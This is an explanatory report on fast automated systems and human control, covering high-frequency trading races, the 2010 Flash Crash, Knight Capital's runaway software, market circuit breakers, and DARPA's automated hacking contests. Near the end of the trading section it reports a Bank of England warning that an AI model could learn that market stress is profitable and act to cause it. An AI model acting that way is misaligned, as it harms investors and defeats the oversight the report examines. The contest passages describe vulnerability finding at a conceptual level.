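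Many of these firms are market makers, which stand ready to trade with anyone. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $100.00 and sell it at $100.02, earning two cents whenever it does both. Traders call these offers quotes. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks did most market making. Fast firms also make money by trading on other firms' out-of-date quotes before those firms can withdraw them.

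### Why being first takes the whole gain

Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at $100.02 each. The fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures, contracts whose value rises and falls with the same index. The futures price suddenly jumps, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.07. Until the market maker updates its stale quote, anyone can pay $100.02 for a share worth $100.07, a gain of $50 on the 1,000 shares.

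Ten firms see the jump at the same moment, and all of them know what to do. Nine send orders to buy, and the tenth, the market maker, sends a message to withdraw its offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If one of the nine buyers is first by five millionths of a second, it gets all 1,000 shares.

If the ten firms are equally fast, the market maker withdraws in time once in ten such races, so it loses $45 per race on average. To cover this loss, it has to leave a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which ordinary investors pay for. If all ten firms then buy equipment that is twice as fast, each still wins one race in ten and the prize is still $50, but any firm that didn't buy it would win nothing.

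In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) compared the prices of S&P 500 futures in Chicago with those of a New York fund that follows the same index. A price gap large enough to profit from typically lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per opportunity stayed about the same because it depends on the size of the gap, not how long it lasts.

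Firms have spent heavily to trade faster. In 2010 a company opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey that cost about $300 million and shortened the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. It was soon too slow to compete with microwave links.

### What the races are worth

The losers of a race are hard to see in ordinary market data, because an order that arrives too late never changes the list of offers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange message records, which include failed attempts. The data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. The paper counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or withdraw the same quote at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

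The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If the messages had arrived at random, only one or two pairs a day would have looked like a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and by 79 on average. More than 3,000 races of average length would fit one after another into the quarter of a second a person needs to react. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded.

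Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and most of the losses. Luck could also decide a race. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first.

The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in total in the UK. Their less certain estimate for the world's stock markets is $5 billion a year, ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. Races would cost an investor about £50 on a trade of £1 million of shares. Exchanges could reduce investors' cost of trading by an estimated 17% by eliminating the races.

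In these races, all the firms have the same information, and the first to act on it gains money at another trader's expense without having judged any company better. Prices in New York catch up with those in Chicago a little earlier, but this is worth very little to someone saving for retirement.

Aquilina and colleagues say that trading became clearly cheaper for investors when computers replaced trading floors, though most of the improvement came early, before firms were competing over microseconds. Later gains in speed mostly decided which firm made the profit.

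A person who had to approve each order would lose every one of these races, whatever tools they had, so the speed argument is right about this kind of trading. But the profit from winning races is limited by how often quotes go stale, and a fund manager who correctly expects a company to do well over five years can profit without winning any.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already down because of worries about Greek debt when they fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the fall. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces it to one large sale made when investors were already nervous.

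At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. It had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time it used a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes.

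The program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but volume also rises when the same contracts keep changing hands. Suppose 1,000 contracts go straight to investors who want to keep them. The volume is 1,000, and the program sells 90 in the next minute. If each contract instead passes through five fast firms before reaching such an investor, the volume is 6,000 and the program sells 540, though investors want no more contracts than before.

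In 14 seconds at about 2:45, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their overall holdings. They were passing contracts back and forth while few other buyers remained.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, under a rule the exchange had set in advance to prevent a chain of automatic sales from pushing the price too far at once. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

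The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the official report gives much the same account. Still, the price might have turned without the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program behind the large sale had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until 2:51, as the price rose. The market could absorb the remaining 40,000 once buyers returned, which suggests that a brief shortage of buyers did more damage than the size of the sale.

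Five seconds isn't long enough for a person to find out what has happened. Writing about the official report, the political blogger Kevin Drum (2010) found it "kinda scary" that the market no longer moved at human speed. His worry is reasonable, but the pause could keep up with the problem because people had chosen the rule beforehand. It also caused little enough disruption to be used often. The exchange group's markets had 77 such pauses in 2010, only eight of them in stock index contracts.

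The pause didn't cover individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed many buyers from the market at once. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that market makers never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. Automatic shutdowns can cause a market to break down if too many participants stop at once, even though shutting down a reactor nearly always makes it safer.

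In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US financial advisers blamed the turmoil of the May 6 flash crash mainly on too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, reports this survey but finds that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash. They traded as they had on the three previous days, keeping small holdings and trading in large volumes. Their speed can still do harm, because passing contracts along within seconds works well when another buyer is waiting but does little to support a price when everyone is doing it.

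### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. The program responsible split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. In late July, when Knight's technicians were installing new code for the program, one technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

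The eighth server still had code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that used to switch on that function now switched on the new one on the updated servers, but it still switched on the old one on the eighth. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and it never tested whether the old function still worked. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending out smaller orders long after it had filled the original ones.

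Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, from 212 customer orders. A clerk who entered a wrong order every ten seconds would have made 270 in that time. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and had to buy them back.

From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but they didn't generally read emails of this type. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million within the first second.

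The technicians then looked for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This started the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight's employees could have disconnected the program at any time during those 45 minutes, despite its speed. But because it traded so fast, every minute of hesitation cost about $10 million. The employees acted on a wrong explanation, as the operators at Three Mile Island had. Unlike those operators, they had a fairly safe way to stop everything while they looked for the right explanation, but Knight had given them no clear instructions on when to use it.

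A simple automatic check would have helped more than a faster employee. The program could have compared the orders it sent with the customer orders it received, and stopped when they didn't match. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data in real trading. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders.

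### Limits that work without waiting for a person

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. Since July 2011, brokers have had to check orders before they reach the market. A program must reject orders that are too large, repeat earlier ones or would take the firm past a limit on its total risk. If the limit is $50 million and the firm has committed $49.9 million, it can't send a $200,000 order. A program can run this check thousands of times a second without human approval.

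Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, but its review hadn't considered whether the order-splitting program might fail. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the loss, which had already given other firms a strong reason to check their own systems.

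Other limits apply to the whole market. In May 2010, within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on rules to pause trading in a share if its price moved too far. These rules later became price bands. For most large companies, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, trades must be between $95 and $105, so the price can't fall to a cent within seconds. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

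Regulators also tightened the circuit breakers that stop all US share trading. On the day of the Flash Crash, these required a fall of at least 10%, which the market didn't quite reach. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. Trading stopped this way four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to read the news, call one another and change their programs' instructions.

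Pauses can also do harm, so tighter limits don't always make a market safer. On August 24, 2015, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds. When trading stops in a fund or in the shares it holds, market makers find it harder to work out what the fund is worth and may stop quoting a price for it.

Many brokers and exchanges also have a kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. A person can press it, or a program can trigger it when losses reach a limit. The program is more useful in the first seconds, but a person can still help when something goes wrong that no limit covers, provided they don't wait for a full explanation before pressing it.

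### Taking the prize out of speed

None of these limits ends the races over stale quotes. An exchange can reduce these races with a speed bump, a short delay added to incoming orders. Delaying every message equally would not help, since the fastest firm would still come first. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but updates the prices of certain orders without that delay, so those prices can change before a faster trader takes advantage of them. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that trade on an existing quote, which would give the market maker time to withdraw the quote.

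Budish and his coauthors propose a bigger change, called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then carry out all the trades at a single price, instead of handling orders one at a time. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its offer at $100.02. If it didn't, the nine other firms would have to compete on price and bid close to $100.07. The market maker would lose almost nothing, and arriving five microseconds sooner would make no difference.

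In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) add that batches would make markets more stable. Continuous trading is in effect designed as if computers were infinitely fast, whereas real ones can fall behind when a burst of orders arrives. Batches would end the race for microseconds, but a tenth of a second would still be too short for a person to take part. Continuous trading remains the usual method on large stock exchanges. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the few firms making billions from it have good reason to want to keep it.

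### What people kept

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash as evidence that we can regulate dangerous uses of AI as they arise. They say that automated trading probably played a part in the crash and that new curbs such as circuit breakers followed.

High-frequency trading supports their main point. People no longer carry out the trades, but they choose the strategies, set each program's limits and write the exchange's rules. The fast programs are also narrow, so one that trades against outdated quotes can't start lending money on its own.

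But two features of stock markets make this kind of control easier than it would be elsewhere. First, much of the damage is reversible, since exchanges can cancel trades and prices can recover. This allowed regulators to learn from the Flash Crash with bearable losses, though it didn't save Knight, because most of its trades stood. Second, an exchange can make everyone wait, because all orders to it pass through its computers. Even the fastest programs couldn't trade E-Minis during the five-second pause. Burglars, by contrast, don't have to go through a central system that could delay them all.

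High-frequency trading also gives the speed argument some support. Firms gave up human approval because a firm that kept it would have lost the business to faster rivals, not because anyone had shown that programs judged shares better. If the same pressure reached decisions about strategies and limits, people could lose those too, even if they made them at least as well as the programs did.

Newer AI makes this a practical question, though not in the races themselves. Even at 750 tokens a second, a language model needs about 1,300 microseconds to produce one token, more than a hundred times the usual winning margin. Language models are more useful for reading news, writing trading software and suggesting strategies, which people still do. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported in November 2024 that only 2% of financial firms' uses of AI made decisions fully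 autonomously. That figure covers everything from fraud detection to customer service, so it is weak evidence about trading.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead many firms to take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis. This is another case of shared errors, since a hundred firms that rely on similar models may all try to sell at once. The committee also said a model could learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make it more likely. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the authorities for their wait-and-see approach and called for AI-specific stress tests.

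These are warnings about what might happen, not reports of crashes that AI has caused. Price bands and pauses would slow a sudden collapse whether the programs behind it were simple or sophisticated. They would be much less effective against a strategy that harmed the market over several weeks while staying within every limit. People would have time to stop such a strategy, but they would first have to recognize what it was doing.

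## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

In high-frequency trading, every firm knows what a stale quote is worth, so speed alone decides who profits from it. Breaking into software takes skill as well as speed. In August 2016, two contests in Las Vegas tested how well machines could do it, first against one another and then against some of the world's best human hackers.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. Its contestants were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. At the time people did most of this work by hand, and DARPA (2016) cited estimates that a flaw stayed open for ten months on average before somebody found and repaired it. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, lasted nearly two and a half years and exposed about half a million servers to data theft. DARPA hoped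 that fast machines working on many programs at once could take away the attackers' advantage.

### The rules of the final

More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final on August 4. They set up their machines on a stage, and DARPA then cut off all access to them. The machines played 96 rounds in nine hours and 12 minutes, according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the event.

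The organizers had written more than 80 programs with deliberate flaws, which they gave to the machines without the source code that programmers write and read. All the programs ran on a simplified operating system with no stored files and only seven basic functions, such as sending and receiving data, compared with more than 300 in Linux. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the makers of the third-placed machine, says many of the team thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

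Each machine defended its own copies of the programs and attacked its opponents' copies. In every round, it scored for each program

100 × A × S × E.

The factor A ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how well the program still worked. S was 2 if no opponent broke into the program in that round and 1 if any did. E was 1 plus the share of the six opponents whose copies the machine broke into. A machine that kept its program secure and fully working and broke into two opponents' copies scored 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.33, or about 267. The maximum was 400.

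### How a machine played a round

A machine first looked for inputs that made a program crash. One method, fuzzing, tries huge numbers of random inputs. It is fast but has trouble getting past specific checks. Suppose a program reads a message only if the first four bytes match a certain code. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes, so a fuzzer trying 1,000 random messages a second would take about 50 days on average to find the right one.

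The other main method, symbolic execution, treats each check as an equation and solves it, so it could find the code almost at once. But it works poorly on large programs, because 30 yes-or-no choices in a row allow about a billion paths. Both Mayhem, the eventual winner, and Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, combined the two methods. Symbolic execution found an input that passed the check, and the fuzzer then tried variations on it.

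To score from a crash, the machine had to turn it into an exploit, an input that took control of the program or read secret data from its memory. It also produced a patch, a repaired version of its own copy of the program, and had to decide whether to use it.

### When a repair costs more than it saves

Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round, in which it scored nothing. Opponents could also download the patch and look for mistakes. A patched program lost points if it ran more than 5% slower or if the patch broke one of its functions.

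Suppose a program stays in play for ten more rounds, and the machine has a perfect patch ready. If we leave out points for attacking, the choice looks like this:

| | Nobody breaks in | Somebody would break in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 2,000 points | 1,000 points |
| Install the patch at once | 1,800 points | 1,800 points |

Patching gains 800 points if an attack is coming and loses 200 if it isn't, so it raises the expected score only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. If the patch also reduces A to 0.9, that threshold rises to 38%. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) reports that the machines exploited only 20 of the programs, about a quarter, so a machine that patched every program could easily lose points overall.

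ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem, gave it rules for guessing when an attack was likely. Alex Rebert, the team's leader, explained them to Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*. If Mayhem found a flaw within seconds, its opponents had probably found it too, so it was time to patch. Mayhem also sent opponents inputs that crashed their programs but did no further harm, to try to make them waste a round on patching.

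### How Mayhem won while malfunctioning

Mayhem led for most of the contest but stopped making useful attacks partway through. DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), the referees' record, shows that Mayhem's team reported the problem in round 67. The referees found that Mayhem was uploading exploits for programs no longer in the contest, including one removed 17 rounds earlier. They paused the game but found no fault in their own equipment. DARPA then said the team could restart Mayhem if all the teams agreed, but not all of them did.

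David Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, later wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* that the program had crashed after round 40. That doesn't quite match the log, which shows that Mayhem was still uploading valid patches in round 86 and uploaded an exploit in round 95. One of its engineers suspected that data was arriving faster than Mayhem could process it. The team had never tested it in a game that long.

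In fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, a security researcher used DARPA's data to work out what a machine that did nothing at all would have scored. Adding up the rounds before and after Mayhem's trouble began gives these totals:

| Machine | First 41 rounds | Last 55 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (1st) | 119,224 | 150,818 | 270,042 |
| Xandra (2nd) | 110,222 | 151,814 | 262,036 |
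| Mechanical Phish (3rd) | 108,117 | 146,335 | 254,452 |
| A machine that did nothing | 107,300 | 151,200 | 258,500 |

Mayhem won because it built a lead of about 9,000 points over Xandra while it worked properly, and it lost almost nothing by doing little afterwards. A machine that did nothing would have come third and won $750,000. This estimate may somewhat overstate how well it would have done, as fuzyll admits, because some exploits that failed against patched programs might have worked against an unpatched one. But the result suggests that the machines' patches often did about as much harm as good.

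### Old flaws and repair times

Some of the contest's programs contained versions of famous flaws, to test whether the machines could have dealt with them. One was the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that six of the seven machines patched the Slammer flaw and six patched Heartbleed, all within minutes. Only one produced a working exploit for Heartbleed, so some of the others may have protected the program in a general way without identifying the exact flaw.

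DARPA set the machines the task of finding and patching flaws "within seconds", which was not a measured time. A patched program also had to wait out a round of at least five minutes before it ran. The referees' log shows that all seven machines had produced at least one successful exploit by round 5, about 40 minutes after the start. That is still thousands of times shorter than ten months, though the contest's programs were much simpler than most commercial software.

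How much such speed would have helped depends on which step was slow. With Heartbleed, the slow step was discovery, so a machine that found the flaw early could have saved years. With SQL Slammer, Microsoft had published a patch six months before the worm appeared, but many computer owners hadn't installed it, so producing the patch in five minutes would have made little difference to them.

### Mayhem against people

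Mayhem's prize included a place in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The contest began the next day and lasted about two days. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's challenge, said beforehand that anything better than last place would be shocking. He expected automation to have an advantage only in the first few minutes.

Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), the organizers' official results, lists Mayhem last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winners, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), had 113,555. The organizers add that Mayhem was ahead of human teams many times during the game. Rebert recalled that it was ahead of only one or two teams during the main part of the contest.

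The scores probably make Mayhem look closer to the winners than it was. The game used DARPA's format, in which a machine that did nothing earned 45% of the maximum score, so much of every team's total may have come from keeping its programs running.

The organizers had changed their usual game to suit the machine. Human teams had to learn DARPA's operating system and submit their attacks to a scoring server instead of breaking into their opponents' computers directly. The qualifying round had given them some warning by including programs for the new system. PPP also had an unusual advantage because its captain had spent two years working on Mayhem.

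Mayhem had worse problems, which its builders described to Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*. DARPA was so worried about leaks that the DEF CON organizers had to build their own version of the contest's equipment, and they had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The organizers' records of network traffic swapped the sender and the receiver. Human players noticed and read them the other way round, but Mayhem couldn't use them at all, so it couldn't study its opponents' attacks, from which a team can learn a great deal. Rebert spent a night correcting this, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes, but it came last even with his help.

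The tasks also differed. DARPA's final had dozens of programs, many of them fairly easy, while DEF CON had about a dozen at most, all very hard. An engineer who worked on Mayhem and played for PPP says he still doesn't know how well Mayhem would have done on equal terms.

### What the human teams used

The teams that beat Mayhem also used automation. PPP had written programs to help analyze the contest software, including a small fuzzing system that resembled Mayhem but did less. Shellphish competed as a mixed team with Mechanical Phish and finished tenth. Rebert pointed out that we can't tell from such a result how much of the credit belongs to the people and how much to the machine.

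The rules made every patch public, so a team could install an opponent's patch instead of writing its own. Copying from people was risky, because they might have hidden a back door in the patch. PPP knew that Mayhem wouldn't do this, so it took some of Mayhem's patches, and other teams did the same. Mayhem's quick patching could therefore soon help its opponents as well. Attackers outside a contest don't have to publish their tools, so defenders can't count on being able to copy them.

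Mayhem sometimes did better than the experts. George Hotz, a PPP player famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, found a flaw that let him write a single zero in the wrong place in memory. He thought it would be annoying to exploit. While he was still working on it, Mayhem used the same flaw to attack PPP with a multi-step exploit.

More often the machines failed because they couldn't determine what a program was for. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tested how much people could help with this, using a modified version of Mechanical Phish on 85 programs. The system assigned people with no security training to use a program and produce inputs that made it do something new. A person can often tell from the on-screen text how to play a game, for example, whereas a fuzzer can only detect that most of its inputs trigger nothing new. The system found 36 flaws by itself and 56 with this help.

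Here the machine decided what to work on and gave people small jobs, so they weren't tool-augmented humans in the sense of making the decisions. The arrangement still shows that a little ordinary understanding can help a fast machine a lot.

A machine like Mayhem can also be useful when people decide what to do with its findings. Brumley writes that in 2014 Mayhem tested every program in Debian, a popular version of Linux, in less than a week. It found nearly 14,000 flaws and narrowed them down to 250 new ones, and his team reported the more important of these to Debian's developers. He was promoting his company's product, but the example shows how a machine can help by working through thousands of programs. In 2019, ForAllSecure's service still mostly pointed out problems for human experts to fix.

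### A fast machine with worse judgment

The speed argument assumes that the machine's judgment is as good as a competent person's. Mayhem was much faster than the people at DEF CON but worse at understanding difficult programs, so its defeat isn't strong evidence against the argument. The defeat counts against the simpler idea that enough speed will make up for poor judgment. For example, guessing a four-byte code at random takes 50 days at 1,000 guesses a second and about an hour at a million, but an eight-byte code would take more than half a million years even at the faster rate.

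The DEF CON format also gave people time to use their better judgment. Teams had two days for about a dozen programs, so they could spend hours on each one. In DARPA's final, a new program arrived every six or seven minutes on average. Neither contest tested human teams at that pace, at which they might well have lost to Mayhem, at least on the easier programs.

To test the speed argument properly, we would need a machine that understands programs about as well as the experts. DARPA came closer to such a test with its next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams could use language models.

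## The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025

Cyber reasoning systems in the AI Cyber Challenge could use language models, which can read a program and often work out what it is for, something Mayhem could not do. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system before the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

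Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*, using the teams' code, the organizers' database and discussions with most of the people involved. Some of these researchers belonged to the winning team or to a company that helped organize the contest, but they are frank about what went wrong.

The seven systems ran for about 143 hours, with no human intervention allowed. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In 2016 the machines had attacked one another and worked on small programs written for the contest, without the source code. The new systems each worked alone and received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java. The largest project, the network analysis program Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines of code. An input that crashed a program was enough to prove a flaw, so a system no longer had to take control of the program.

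The organizers planted 63 flaws in copies of these projects. They based most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that a language model couldn't just remember the answer from its training. Challenges that covered a whole project lasted 12 hours, and those that covered only a recent change to the code lasted six. For every scored challenge, the organizers gave the systems a place to start by supplying harnesses, which are small programs that feed inputs into part of a project.

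### How much speed was worth

A crashing input earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. A system could earn another point for judging whether a warning about the code was genuine, and more for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw. The value of a submission fell steadily to half by the deadline:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed)).

In a six-hour challenge, a patch was worth 5.6 points after 45 minutes, 4.5 after three hours and 3 at the deadline. A system that took five minutes earned only 6% more than one that took 45. Slow patches kept at least half their value, unlike in a trading race, where the firm that comes second gets nothing.

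The contest also punished inaccuracy. If r is the share of a team's submissions to a challenge that were accurate, the team's points for that challenge were multiplied by

1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>.

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. This penalty was lenient, since a volunteer who maintains a project would have to read the wrong patches as well as the right ones. Even so, the company Theori lost 16 points for inaccuracy, which dropped it from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits.

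### How fuzzers and language models worked together

All seven teams ran many fuzzers in parallel. Lacrosse ran 300 to 500, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). The teams then used language models to make up for the fuzzers' weaknesses.

In most systems, a model read the harness and wrote a short program that generated plausible inputs, such as valid PDF files, for the fuzzers to vary at random. In some systems, when the fuzzers got stuck at a check in the code, a model tried to write an input that would pass it. Five teams also had models look for flaws directly. An agent read the code, tried to build an input that would cause a crash, ran it and revised it. Its failed attempts were still useful to the fuzzers, because an input that almost triggers a flaw may need only a small random change to trigger it.

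Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws ordinary fuzzing could find by itself. They ran it for up to six hours on 16 processor cores, using only harnesses that led to a planted flaw. In three runs it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that it missed. Triggering some of these required input such as a properly formed spreadsheet or text that the program would decode before using it.

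According to the study, language models account for most of this improvement, but this is an inference because the contest's records rarely show which technique found a flaw. Results from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain support the inference. Its system added almost nothing except language models to basic fuzzing, and it found several of the flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges about a recent code change, where a model that could interpret the change could use it to narrow the search to roughly the right place.

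### What variety added to Team Atlanta's system

The winner, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Its system, Atlantis, contained three groups of programs for finding flaws. One specialized in C and one in Java. The third, Multilang, handled both languages, relied more on language models and avoided techniques that require changes to how a project is built. Team Atlanta says it designed the groups to share little, so that a failure in one wouldn't stop the others.

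*ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), counts 118 crashing inputs that passed the organizers' automatic check. Multilang produced 84 of them, the C group 18 and the Java group 15, and the origin of one is unknown. On Java projects, the Java specialists produced 15 and Multilang 8. The specialists therefore contributed usefully, but the count doesn't show how many flaws Atlantis would have missed without them, because several inputs can trigger the same flaw and part of the record is missing.

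The results of all seven teams are better evidence that variety helps. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, while Atlantis, the most successful system, found 43 flaws in total. So the other six systems found at least 11 planted flaws that Atlantis missed, even though Atlantis spent more than any of them.

Atlantis used eight repair agents that worked in different ways. Team Atlanta's own account counts six, apparently leaving out two existing agents that it borrowed. Atlantis used the method of repeated attempts with a verifier, in which each agent tried to repair a flaw and the system stopped once any of them produced a patch that passed its tests. To check a patch, the system rebuilt the program, ran the crashing input again and then ran the project's own tests.

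Checking repairs was the slow part. Checking one could take more than ten minutes for the web server nginx, and Team Atlanta gives this as its reason for not using many more agents. Wireshark takes nearly eight minutes to build even on a 128-core machine. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each repair, and building Wireshark used up most of that, so a language model that wrote ten times as fast would hardly have helped. One of Atlantis's agents could repair one Wireshark flaw in a laboratory test, but no system repaired that flaw in the contest.

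### The results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws, repaired 43 and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

Two sets of percentages are in circulation because DARPA corrected its count of the planted flaws. It first counted 70 and announced that the systems had found 77% of them and repaired 61%. After a recount it corrected the total to 63, the number the study also uses, which raised the figures to 86% and 68%. DARPA's text describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but it is a share of all 63. The systems repaired 80% of the flaws they identified.

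These results were much better than those of the semifinal in August 2024. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, his slides for the prize ceremony, Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, reports that the semifinal systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws, repaired 15 and took an average of two hours per patch. Better language models probably explain part of the improvement, but the final also used different flaws, the teams had another year to prepare, and in the semifinal a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself.

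The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches for them, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 repairs. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, says that engineers eventually reproduced 27 issues, though some weren't security problems. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect errors of any type when the software processes a document, so the project doesn't treat such errors as flaws.

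| Team | Score | Flaws found | Accurate patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
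| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task, which is easy to mistake for the cost of a repair. In Carney's slides, a patch is only one kind of success, along with a crashing input, a judgment about a warning and a set of linked findings. Dividing the teams' total spending of $359,000 by the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA says they repaired gives about $6,600 per repair.

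DARPA's figure of $152 per success looks low even if successes of any kind count. At that cost there would have been about 2,360 successes, but the study's figures imply only about 430 accurate submissions, or about $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, which the study leaves out. Lacrosse alone generated more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw.

### Why reliability decided the contest

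Lacrosse then ran out of computing resources and crashed. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third of the contest's seven phases, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Team Atlanta built up most of its lead after that. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta but scored very little for repairs because the program that submitted its patches had a fault. Team Atlanta's own system, Atlantis, failed on every challenge from Apache POI.

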